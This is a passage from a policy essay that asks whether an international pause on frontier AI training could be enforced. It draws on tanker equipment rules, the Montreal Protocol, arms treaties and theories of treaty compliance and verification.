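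Compared with the discharge limits, the tank rules were easier to monitor, involved more people who could refuse to help a cheat, required less work from governments and carried a heavier penalty. Because these features all changed together, the evidence can't show how much each contributed to compliance. Mitchell's comparison is good at ruling out explanations outside the rules, such as the countries involved or the period. Separating the features would require ports that inspected ships but had no power to detain them, or ports that could detain ships but rarely inspected them. A low number of detentions would not help either, because detentions would be rare whether the threat of detention deterred violations or other measures prevented them.

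Still, the case counts against part of the managerial account. Ambiguity and weak capacity do not explain why discharges went so far over the limit, since oil companies knew how to reduce them and wanted shipowners to do so. Captains dumped oil because it was cheap and they were unlikely to be caught. Owners also probably would not have kept paying for the tanks if ports had inspected ships, found violations and let the ships sail anyway. The managerial school has a stronger case about the remedy, because the choice of rule achieved much that a larger fine for illegal discharges probably could not have.

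Both schools measure success by the number of ships with the right equipment, not the amount of oil in the sea. Mitchell credits the rules with reducing discharges, which is very plausible because clean ballast contains no oil. But the tanks covered only the ballast. A crew that washed its cargo tanks with water could still pump the dirty water overboard, so the discharge limits remained necessary and hard to enforce.

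### From tankers to AI chips

The obvious parallel for a pause is the AI chip. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them. Applying rules to a few manufacturers is far easier than applying them to every programmer who might start a training run. Chips are also physical objects that an inspector can count, which is one reason the MIRI draft would make owners move large clusters into declared facilities.

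But a chipmaker would have less reason to cooperate than a shipyard had. A yard could charge the owner for the extra tanks, and its business didn't depend on how much oil the ship later discharged. AI companies buy chips largely to train and run better models, so chipmakers might lose many of their sales in a pause. That would give them a motive to lobby against the rules or look for ways round them.

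The larger difference is that segregated ballast tanks keep the water away from the oil, so once a ship has them, nobody needs to watch what the captain does with the ballast. A legal chip in a declared data centre, however, can serve customers of an existing model one day and start a forbidden training run the next. Counting chips would limit how large such a run could be, but it would not show which computations the chips were doing. An agreement that let companies keep their data centres would therefore still need rules on conduct, and inspectors would face some of the difficulties of the patrol that tried to judge a slick from the air. A closer equivalent of the ballast tank would be a chip that physically could not take part in a large training run, or a cap on chips low enough that nobody had enough for such a run. Devices that track or monitor chips would help inspectors, but they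 would not prevent misuse as a separate tank does.

Detention would also be hard to apply to data centres. Tankers do business by visiting other countries, where officials can hold them without the consent of the owner or flag state. A data centre stays in one country, usually under the protection of a government that wants it to run. Foreign governments could refuse to supply more chips or spare parts, but that would have little effect at first on a country with a large stock, and even less on one that could make its own.

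The private part of the system also has gaps when states want it to fail. The Kyiv School of Economics (KSE 2025) searched 42 public databases and could identify liability insurance for only 63.5 per cent of the world's tankers. The rest may have cover that outsiders can't trace, but port officials can't easily rely on insurers they can't identify. The study looked in particular at the "shadow fleet" that carries Russian oil, a trade the Russian government wants to continue.

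In the tanker case, the offenders were mostly private firms, and no government's security depended on dumping oil. A few evasions also did little harm. If 1 per cent of the roughly 14,000 tankers that KSE counts had the wrong tanks, those 140 ships would make the sea somewhat dirtier. Under a pause, however, one large hidden cluster might be enough for a breakout, and the government that should shut it down might be running it.

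## The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and plastic foam. These chemicals drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that shields the ground from most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. As with tanker oil, private firms did the damage and governments had to make them stop. Governments have largely done so under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, the parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

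The Montreal Protocol began with weak obligations and grew into a ban. Chayes and Chayes hope for this kind of progress when governments settle for a loose agreement first. Downs and colleagues doubt that the treaty required much of its members.

### From no cuts to a ban

In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised to cooperate on research and share data, but didn't agree to cut anything. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban most CFC spray cans, as some already had at home. The European Community, whose firms were large producers, would accept only a ceiling on production capacity, which would have let its factories increase production. Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring.

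| Year | Agreement | Main change for industrialised countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Vienna Convention | Research and data sharing, with no cuts |
| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | CFCs cut to half their 1986 level from mid-1998 |
| 1990 | London changes | CFCs ended by 2000 |
| 1992 | Copenhagen changes | CFCs ended by 1996, and limits on HCFCs, which are less harmful substitutes |
| 2007 | Montreal adjustment | Faster end to HCFCs |
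| 2016 | Kigali Amendment | Cuts in HFCs, substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate |

Developing countries had looser limits at first and about ten more years to comply, but they eventually had to meet the same limits as other countries. Their final deadline for phasing out CFCs was 2010.

The protocol has an unusual rule that made it easier to tighten. The parties can use an "adjustment" to speed up the schedule for a substance they already control, and this binds every party without a new ratification. Only new substances need an amendment, which binds just the states that ratify it. A government that joined in 1988 to halve its use of CFCs therefore had to end that use a few years later, unless it withdrew. By 1998 the parties had adjusted or amended the protocol seven times, according to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008).

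This supports the managerial claim that a shallow treaty can deepen, but the scientific evidence and the industry's position were changing too. In September 1987, researchers still disagreed about what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. By March 1988, an international scientific review had linked it to CFCs, and within two weeks DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making them. When governments met in London in 1990, they had better evidence and faced less industry opposition than they had in Montreal.

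A loose first agreement doesn't guarantee a strict second one, since other treaties have started the same way and deepened much less. Barrett points out that compliance with the 1992 climate convention was perfect because it didn't require anyone to cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 then required modest cuts from rich countries. By 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30 per cent above its target, and in 2011 it announced it would withdraw.

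### Was the protocol shallow?

Barrett was once a critic of the protocol. In 1994 he wrote that it "may not have increased global net benefits substantially" compared with what countries would have achieved without cooperating. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, also economists, concluded in the same year that the protocol had codified cuts that polluters were already prepared to make, and thought it might be "more symbolic than a true instance of a cooperative equilibrium". Downs and colleagues quote both judgements as evidence that the treaty gave states little incentive to cheat.

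In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol's cuts would cost the United States $21 billion. It estimated that the country would gain about $1.4 trillion even if it made the cuts alone, mostly because fewer Americans would die of skin cancer, and about $3.6 trillion if other countries cut too. A government that believed these figures would have cut CFCs whatever others did, and would have had no reason to cheat.

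The legal scholar Cass Sunstein stresses, however, that no country could make significant progress on ozone depletion by itself, especially in the long run. This is compatible with the American estimate, since the United States could gain a great deal by acting alone and still see the ozone layer deteriorate because other countries kept producing CFCs.

The criticism also came early. In 1994 rich countries had not yet reached their 1996 deadline, and developing countries would face no limits on CFCs until 1999. World consumption fell from about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to about a tenth of that by 2001, mostly after the protocol took effect in 1989. The treaty was clearly deep for India, which had been planning to expand its production and use of CFCs before it joined, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

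In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman of NASA simulated what would have happened without any controls, with emissions of ozone-depleting substances growing by 3 per cent a year. By 2065 the simulated world had lost 67 per cent of its ozone compared with 1980. Severe depletion over the poles lasted all year, and the radiation that causes sunburn more than doubled in northern mid-latitude summers. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) credits the phase-out of these substances with preventing hundreds of millions of cases of skin cancer and cataracts in the United States alone.

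These studies show how much the phase-out mattered, but not how much of it was due to the treaty. Newman's team compared the real world with one in which nobody regulated CFCs. Barrett's 1994 paper compared it with one in which each country regulated them as far as its own interests justified. In that world the United States would probably have cut CFCs a great deal, and India and China probably much less. The critics were therefore mostly right about what the 1987 text required of the United States, but the later protocol required far more of countries that had been planning to increase their CFC use.

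### Money, consultation and substitutes

In June 1990 representatives of sixty countries met in London to renegotiate the protocol, as Gallagher recounts. They agreed to end CFCs and set up the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' costs of complying. By July 2007 donors had contributed $2.27 billion. A refrigerator factory might use the money to replace its equipment, for instance, or a ministry to hire people to license imports.

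The fund is the protocol's strongest evidence for the managerial school, because it treats compliance as a matter of capacity. But it also bought the consent of India and China, which had stayed out of the 1987 agreement and joined only after the fund existed. The payments also give donors some leverage, because a state that breaks the protocol's rules could lose money it depends on.

The parties handle breaches through a committee of ten states. Any party can report another, the secretariat can raise a problem, and a state can report itself. The committee looks for an "amicable solution", usually a plan with yearly targets. If that fails, the full meeting of the parties can offer help, issue a caution, or suspend some of the state's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in controlled substances with other parties. Most cases end with the plan. This procedure closely matches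 what Chayes and Chayes recommend, though a state negotiating its plan knows that the meeting can suspend its rights.

The OECD listed the fund, this procedure and the use of trade restrictions among the protocol's innovations in international environmental law. It also helped that affordable substitutes turned out to exist. Barrett notes that the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to make the replacements. The treaty created a market for these replacements as it closed the old one, which gave DuPont and its competitors a reason to support a ban they had once opposed.

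Neither school's remedies account for this, though Downs and his co-authors concede that new technology can do more than enforcement. With cheap substitutes, a country could change its plans a great deal and still gain little by going back to CFCs. Barrett calls the starting conditions "unusually favourable", and frontier AI has no comparable substitute. But he also says protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight, and that the treaty made a huge difference.

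### Trade restrictions and the decision to join

The difference Barrett stresses most is the protocol's ban on trade between parties and non-parties in ozone-depleting substances and products that contain them. A country that stayed out would lose its suppliers and customers in member countries. The original text also provided for a possible later ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with the chemicals. Experts found that impracticable, and the parties never adopted it.

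A threat to close markets to outsiders works only if outsiders believe it. If CFC factories could move to a country outside the treaty and sell to members, the members would lose business and the ozone layer would be no better off. Closing their markets was therefore in the members' own interest. According to Barrett, the threat was credible enough that members never had to carry it out.

Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) develops this into a general theory. Since no authority can force a state to join a treaty, the treaty itself has to change the incentives so that states gain by joining. Barrett calls such a treaty self-enforcing.

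An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose there are ten identical countries, and a country that ends CFC use loses 3 units but gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all ten do it, each has a net gain of 7. If only nine do, the tenth gains 9, so each country would prefer to leave the work to the others. Now suppose that treaty members and non-members stop trading with each other, and that a country loses 0.5 units for each trading partner cut off.

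| Other countries inside the treaty | Result of joining | Result of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 7 | 4.5 |

With the trade ban, a country does better to stay out if six or fewer others have joined, and better to join if seven or more have. Past that point, no member gains by leaving. The ban turns a mixed-motive game into something close to a coordination game, in which the main difficulty is getting enough countries to join at the start. The protocol's drafters dealt with this by delaying its entry into force until at least eleven states, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

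The same example illustrates the enforcement school's main point. If ending CFC use cost 6 instead of 3, a country would gain 4 by joining once the other nine had, but 4.5 by staying out. Sustaining the treaty would then require a harsher trade ban. Barrett adds that harsher threats tend to be less believable, and that governments facing penalties may weaken the obligations.

The trade restrictions and the payments probably both influenced India's decision to join in 1992, and their effects are hard to separate. India's potential export market was shrinking because it couldn't trade with countries that had signed, and the fund promised to pay for its phase-out. The restrictions had been in the text since 1987 and had not brought in India or China by themselves, but they cost outsiders more as more countries joined.

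The trade ban mainly penalizes states that stay out of the treaty, so a government could have joined to keep its trade and then cheated. The parties' power to suspend a member's rights partly addresses this problem. In the 1990s, it became a practical question whether they would use that power against a powerful state.

### Russia and the other former Soviet states

Russia inherited the Soviet Union's obligations and its CFC factories, but its economy was collapsing. In May 1995, speaking also for Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine, it told the other parties that the five countries could not meet the 1996 deadline and asked for more time. The committee decided to treat this as a report of non-compliance, although Russia had meant it as a request to relax the rules.

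That December the parties recommended international help for Russia, on condition that it supplied better data and a detailed plan. They also allowed it to export CFCs only to other former Soviet states that relied on it. Russia objected to the restriction, but the other parties adopted the decision anyway. Meanwhile, smugglers were selling Russian CFCs in Western countries, where the phase-out had pushed up prices.

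Russia didn't qualify for the Multilateral Fund, which serves only developing countries, so its funding came from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, and from individual governments. In 1998 donors agreed with the World Bank to pay for closing Russia's remaining CFC plants, and production stopped at the end of 2000, almost five years late. Belarus, Ukraine, the Baltic states and several Central Asian countries also missed deadlines, agreed on schedules with the committee, and received grants.

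Much of this supports the managerial account. Russia announced its breach in advance, lacked money, and stopped once others paid. Nobody imposed general sanctions. But the help came with conditions, and a state that refused to accept a schedule risked losing its grants. The parties also restricted Russia's exports, which limited what it could earn from the breach.

Zaelke and Higdon, in *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law*, argue that combining deterrence with assistance improves compliance more than either does alone. The parties took roughly this approach with Russia. The case can't show whether unconditional funding would have been enough, or whether export restrictions alone would have achieved anything.

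### The unexpected CFC-11

Russia had declared its breach, but the next large breach was secret. Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to make insulating foam. Every party was supposed to stop producing it by 2010, and official reports showed almost no production after that. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that since 2012 the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had been falling only about half as fast as before.

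Old foam and refrigerators leak CFC-11 for decades, but these leaks should have shrunk each year as less of the gas remained. Montzka's team calculated that annual emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, and concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 again. Air samples from Hawaii suggested that the new emissions came from eastern Asia.

Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 foam companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11, which was banned but cheaper than the legal alternative. In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues used measurements from a South Korean and a Japanese island to show that eastern China's emissions were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The increase came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei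 and explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Few stations could detect emissions from other industrial regions, so the source of the rest remains uncertain.

The other parties pressed China at their meetings and asked for more information, but they didn't suspend its trade rights. China inspected foam makers, shut down illegal production and promised to do more monitoring itself. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their 2008–2012 average. Eastern China appears to have accounted for about 60 per cent of the decline from the peak years.

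Scientists exposed the problem, other governments asked questions, and the Chinese government dealt with it, which is close to how the managerial school recommends that states handle violations. Within China, however, officials enforced the rules by closing illegal operations. Beijing had little to lose by doing this, because the offenders were small foam and chemical companies, and protecting them would have damaged its reputation without much benefit. The case is much weaker evidence of what would happen if a government had ordered the production itself.

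The case is also a warning about relying on national compliance reports, which did not reveal the breach. The parties learned of it only because scientists were measuring the air, partly for other reasons. More than five years passed between the first extra emissions and their discovery. The parties could tolerate that delay because the ozone layer changes slowly and a few years of illegal foam production set back its recovery only somewhat.

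### Recovery and monitoring in 2025 and 2026

The size of the ozone hole varies greatly with the weather. According to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO 2026), the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The ozone deficit over the Antarctic reached 36.7 million tons at its worst, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area since 1979, averaging about 25 million square kilometres at its peak. The Ozone Secretariat attributes its size mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica, and says ozone levels stayed higher than in the worst years of the early 2000s.

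The level of ozone-depleting substances is a steadier measure of recovery than the size of the ozone hole in any one year. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that these substances have fallen by about a third over Antarctica since around 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared. If current policies continue, WMO expects ozone to return to 1980 values by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

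The ozone layer could take longer to recover even if every party obeys the rules, because much of the production that is delaying recovery is legal. The protocol exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) shows that these emissions are slowing recovery. The delay is about seven years, according to Scientific Frontline's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026).

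The parties have kept extending the treaty. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all of them had met their first targets for HFCs by October 2026, and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. In November 2026 the parties agreed in Kigali on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier years.

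They made less progress on detecting breaches. The station on South Korea's Jeju island that helped to trace CFC-11 is not very sensitive to emissions from western China or eastern Japan. Even for eastern China, its results can be imprecise. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* estimates that the region could account for about a third of the global rise in emissions of this HCFC between 2017 and 2020, but the uncertainty is so large that it might account for all of the rise or none. New sites can help. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* used data from two stations in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, which were more sensitive than the Jeju station to emissions from much of eastern China.

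But the WMO warns that the network of ground stations that track the ozone layer is shrinking (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026). In Kigali the parties discussed adding stations to detect controlled substances in poorly covered regions, especially in the global South. They acknowledged the need but adopted no decision because they could not agree on matters such as arrangements for host countries. They also failed to agree on measures against illegal trade. Atmospheric measurements still show more HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, than countries' reports can explain. The parties asked their scientists for more analysis and encouraged governments to share emissions data voluntarily.

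## Which precedents a pause resembles

The ozone treaty has lasted almost forty years and become much stricter, while the naval treaty lasted fourteen years and ended when Japan left. A forecast for a pause depends heavily on which treaty the pause resembles more. The last column of the table assumes terms like those of the MIRI draft, and several entries in that column are guesses.

| Feature | Naval treaties | US-Russian arms treaties | Nuclear and biological bans | Tanker equipment rules | Ozone treaty | Pause |
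|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | High | Low at first, higher from 1987 | Low for most members, high for states that wanted the weapons | High for shipowners | Low at first for rich countries, higher later | Very high, and rising over time |
| Gain from cheating | Modest: heavier ships | Small: some extra warheads | Large for a state that wants the weapons | About $5 million per ship | Small once substitutes were cheap | Possibly decisive |
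| Ease of detection | Easy for numbers, hard for tonnage | Easy for launchers, hard for warheads | Fair for nuclear material, poor for biological work | Very easy | Possible, but years late | Easier for large data centres than for hidden chips or research |
| Time to respond | Years | Weeks to years | Years for nuclear weapons, unclear for biological ones | Ample: the tanks stay missing | Years | Unknown, perhaps months |
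| Essential parties | Three | Two | Every state able to build the weapons | States with busy ports | Large producers and consumers | Two at first |
| Substitutes | Carriers, cruisers, submarines | Weapons outside the limits | Allies' protection, other weapons | Few once the rules required tanks | Affordable chemicals | Existing models and specialised AI |
| Private actors | Shipyards | Arms contractors | Nuclear suppliers, drug companies | Owners, shipyards, insurers | Chemical companies that could sell substitutes | AI companies and chipmakers that would lose sales |
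| Penalties | None written | None written | Sanctions, subject to veto | Detention in port | Lost trade and funding | Sanctions, possibly military strikes |
| Duration and ending | 1922–1936, Japan withdrew | 1972–2026, withdrawals and expiry | Since 1970 and 1975, still in force | Since 1983, still in force | Since 1989, still in force | Perhaps decades, with no agreed test for ending |

### The features that change the forecast most

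The gain from cheating matters most in combination with the time to respond. A state that cheated on the naval or strategic arms treaties would still have faced a capable opponent. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that answering each breach in kind can fail when a single breach permanently weakens the victim. His example is a civil war, where a faction that takes control of the state can cripple its opponents. The arms treaties would be a fairly good guide to compliance if a breakout in AI brought only a gradual advantage, but we could learn little from any of the five cases if it permanently weakened the other parties.

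A pause could start with just the United States and China, and two governments can settle terms more easily than two hundred. But much of the pressure in the successful cases came from outsiders such as ports, trading partners and allies, and no outsider has comparable power over either country.

The chemical industry came to support the ozone treaty because it could sell substitutes for the restricted chemicals, but AI companies would have nothing comparable to sell during a pause. Substitutes can also undermine a treaty, as when navies that could not build battleships built aircraft carriers instead. A cap on training compute would similarly encourage companies to get more out of small training runs.

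Written penalties predict compliance less well than one might expect. The naval and strategic arms treaties had none, yet both restrained their parties for more than a decade. A better predictor may be whether each party could quickly match another's violation.

### How the reference class changes the answer

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster treats as similar enough to predict a new one. The broadest reference class for a pause is all treaties, of which there are more than 250,000. States seem to keep most of them, which suggests that they would keep a pause too, but the selection problem makes this class a poor guide.

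Deep security treaties between rivals resemble a pause much more closely, and they make its prospects look worse. There have been few, and those that limited the parties' main weapons, such as the INF Treaty and New START, led to accusations of cheating and eventually ended. An August 2026 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy argues that Washington makes this worse because, to protect the negotiating process, it is reluctant to act on an opponent's violations and keeps to an agreement long after the opponent has stopped. The mild response to Japan's cruisers fits this description, but Washington responded firmly to the Krasnoyarsk radar.

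A pause might still be useful even if it belongs to this class. The class suggests that rivals rarely reach such an agreement, but that one could hold for a decade or more before a party leaves. Plan A needs about ten years, so a pause that lasted as long as the naval treaties might be enough. MIRI thinks a halt may have to last for decades, and few treaties of this kind have lasted that long.

The ozone treaty suggests a third forecast, in which governments start with modest limits and tighten them as evidence accumulates. It is the most encouraging precedent for MIRI's staged approach. But the ozone treaty included a trade ban, and the chemicals it restricted had affordable substitutes. Governments tightened their limits much less under the climate treaties, which had neither advantage.

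Part of the disagreement comes from confusing whether states would sign a pause with whether they would comply after signing. The record of signed treaties is evidence about compliance, but it is almost no help in predicting whether states would sign, because it leaves out the agreements that governments considered and never reached.

### Why rivals so rarely agree to limit arms

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that two rivals could often negotiate much the same balance of power that an arms race would produce, and save money, yet they rarely do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state could remove its rival's fear by letting it inspect everything.

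Their explanation is that inspectors learn more than whether a state is cheating. In their model, one state could arm, while the other watches and can respond by attacking or by arming too. A deal has to be transparent enough that the watching state would probably catch a cheat. It also has to be secure enough that the watching state would not prefer to exploit what it learned. If τ is the probability of detecting secret arming, a deal with inspections is possible only when

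τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max

The minimum level of inspection needed to deter cheating rises with the gain from cheating and the speed at which a state could arm. The maximum level a state will accept falls as inspections expose more unrelated secrets. When the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of inspection works, even if both sides would be better off with a deal. The parties can avoid this problem if spies and satellites provide enough transparency without inspectors.

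This explains why governments between the wars limited battleships but not armies or aircraft. Spies could see a battleship under construction, but aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production. Checking them would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its forces were. Its navy minister worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have shown France that a British promise to defend it was worth little.

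The same trade-off helps explain Iraq's obstruction of inspectors after 1991. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Opening his palaces might have proved that they contained no weapons, but it would have shown his enemies how to reach him. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off. That seems too confident, since Washington might have wanted to remove him anyway.

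Cold War talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded in 1972, after satellites had improved. For the INF Treaty, American negotiators first proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time, then realised that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own factories. The final treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At one production site, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

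This trade-off could be severe for a pause. A data centre may hold model weights, customers' files and military work, and an inspector checking for a forbidden training run might learn about all of them. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers might have avoided the trade-off by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, so that any violation would have been obvious. The MIRI draft similarly limits undeclared clusters to 16 chips, which would prohibit much harmless computing to make dangerous computing easier to find.

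More hopefully, the model also implies that a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, however large the temptation to cheat and however slow the response. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would see a breach at once and could respond as quickly as it would have without a deal. It would lose nothing militarily and would save money in the meantime. This holds for a pause only if parties could restart as fast as they could have continued. A country that had dismantled its clusters and lost its researchers could not, so the agreement would have made it more vulnerable.

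### Why a long future makes bargaining harder

Another obstacle, which Fearon describes, is that states have to agree on terms before they can enforce them, and they usually disagree about which terms are best. States that care a lot about the future have more to lose from being punished for cheating, which makes an agreement easier to enforce. But good terms are also worth more to them, because they will live with those terms for a long time, so each side may hold out in the hope that the other gives in.

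In the simplest version of the model there are two possible deals, each of which favours one side. When neither side gives in at once, the average delay is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here x − y is the difference between the better and the worse deal, c₁ and c₂ are the costs to each state of a year without agreement, and r is the annual rate at which they discount the future. In Fearon's example, the difference is 1, the costs are 5 each and the discount rate is 10 per cent, which gives an average delay of one year. With a discount rate of 1 per cent, it would be ten years. These numbers are illustrative, and other versions of the model allow quicker compromises.

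An open-ended pause would be hard to negotiate because its terms might decide for decades which country leads in AI. The five-year term Finke proposes would give governments less to fight over. But Finke points out that if AI developers expected the limit to lapse, they could use the time to prepare for a burst of new development, so a shorter pause could be easier to negotiate and harder to enforce. If both governments thought that every year of racing was dangerous, they would see more harm in delaying a deal and would settle sooner.

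Lopsided terms are also harder to enforce between equally powerful states, because the state with the worse deal has more reason to cheat. Japan's resentment of its naval ratio fits this pattern, although Japan was weaker than the United States. A pause that preserved the American lead would give China the same reason to cheat, but the United States would find it hard to accept a pause that erased its lead.

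Fearon's model also helps explain why Chayes and Chayes found so little fear of deliberate cheating. Governments rarely bargain seriously over agreements they expect to be unenforceable. Instead, they discuss how to improve monitoring, sign something vague, or don't negotiate at all. Researchers who study real negotiations therefore mostly see cases in which enforcement looked manageable. The "joint guardrails" that Trump and Xi discussed look like a vague agreement, though they could be an early step towards something firmer.

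The two theories differ over the main obstacle to agreement in the early Cold War. Coe and Vaynman find fears about inspection in virtually every negotiation they studied. Fearon gives an example of these fears too. When an American envoy promised that inspectors would not spy, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev replied, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese." But Fearon thinks the terms were the larger obstacle. In a 1955 memorandum, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, which gave Washington a reason to wait for better terms.

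Both obstacles were probably real, and they are hard for outsiders to tell apart. A government that expects to win a race can demand inspections it knows its rival will refuse. If Washington or Beijing insisted on perfect verification, it might be worried about cheating, or it might not want a pause.

### The nuclear analogy

Many proposals for governing AI borrow from nuclear arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record. The usual reasons given for the comparison are the scale of the possible harm, the strategic importance of both technologies, and that both have peaceful and military uses.

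Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, add that nuclear arms control offers the longest record of hostile superpowers making verifiable, high-stakes agreements. This is a good reason to study it. They also say AI researchers already share some intuitions about nuclear deterrence, which makes the comparison easy to explain but doesn't make it more accurate. Their subject is military AI, which is closer to a weapon than the commercial models a pause would restrict.

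Critics think AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that matter for a treaty. Governments built nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead in AI and sell it to the public. Limiting warheads barely affects the civilian economy, but limiting general-purpose AI would affect programming, medicine and many other fields. AI also changes faster than diplomats usually negotiate. Experts still disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the destructive power of nuclear weapons was clear after Hiroshima.

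*The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) emphasises the problem of definition. Nuclear treaties had a clear goal and covered scarce materials, but people disagree even within one country about what "safe" AI would mean. Checking compliance might also require access to models, data and code that companies and governments would refuse to share. These objections are strongest against a treaty that requires AI to be safe. A limit on training compute is much easier to define, though compute is only a rough measure of danger.

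McBride and Thierer also say that states cheat when their security or prosperity is threatened. That is too sweeping, since Russia apparently kept to New START's central limits even during a war.

Muhammad Amir, a security researcher, argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (Australian Institute of International Affairs, 2026) that AI governance can borrow red lines, crisis hotlines and some verification from nuclear arms control, but that a pause could not be enforced because algorithms, talent and computing power are spread across the world economy. He prefers rules that each state has reason to follow whatever its rivals do, such as human control over lethal force. Such rules would be close to coordination games, so they would need little enforcement, but they would not stop anyone from building more capable AI.

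Amir's claim about leverage is partly right. Algorithms do spread, but the largest training runs still need many advanced chips, which few companies make. One work in Hatz's review argues that focusing on chips could make verification about as manageable as it is in nuclear arms control. Another warns that chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and that the nuclear field has no equivalent of a trained model that anyone can copy. Amir also notes that China produced advanced chips despite American export controls, so the leverage from controlling chips may weaken during a long pause.

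Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which approaches failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The most relevant nuclear case for a pause may be the Baruch Plan of 1946, which never became a treaty. It would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activity before the arms race had properly begun. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one study in the review concludes that Moscow saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only later, when the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other states from getting the bomb.

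Advocates of a pause tend to choose more encouraging precedents. Al Ramiah and colleagues examine the NPT, the chemical weapons ban and a voluntary agreement on export controls, but not the Biological Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues cite the protocol on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for preventing the development of a dangerous technology. The protocol bans the use and transfer of these weapons but not their development, and armies gave up little by accepting it.

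### Comparing features, and the limits of five cases

Different parts of a pause resemble different treaties, which a single label such as "an NPT for AI" obscures. A register of large data centres somewhat resembles the tanker rules, since inspectors would look for large physical objects. A ban on research into better algorithms is more like the biological weapons ban, because the forbidden work looks much like permitted work. The bargain between the United States and China would resemble the strategic arms treaties, while efforts to recruit other countries might resemble the ozone treaty if members controlled the supply of chips. Finke likewise finds that AI combines the catastrophic risks of nuclear and biological weapons with the economic sacrifices of environmental treaties.

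It is more useful to ask, for each rule, who would gain by breaking it, how soon others would notice, and what they could still do by then. The answers may change during a pause, for instance if cheaper chips made small clusters more powerful. A treaty that began like SALT I, with violations visible from space, could come to resemble the Biological Weapons Convention, whose violations are much harder to detect.

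The five cases can't be used to estimate the probability that a pause would work. They aren't a random sample, since all are well-documented agreements that scholars already argue about. They also aren't independent, because the United States was a leading party to all of them and several date from the Cold War. And the table compares nine features across only five cases, so many different explanations fit the record equally well.

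Even five successes in five cases would prove little about how reliable such treaties are. If a type of treaty succeeded only 55 per cent of the time, five chosen at random would all succeed about once in twenty tries. The cases are more useful for refuting general claims, because one counterexample is enough. New START shows that rivals can keep important limits without trusting each other, and the Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a state can sponsor a ban while secretly breaking it. None of the five shows how governments behave when they believe that a few months of undetected cheating could put them permanently ahead.

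## Which compliance problems of a pause could be managed

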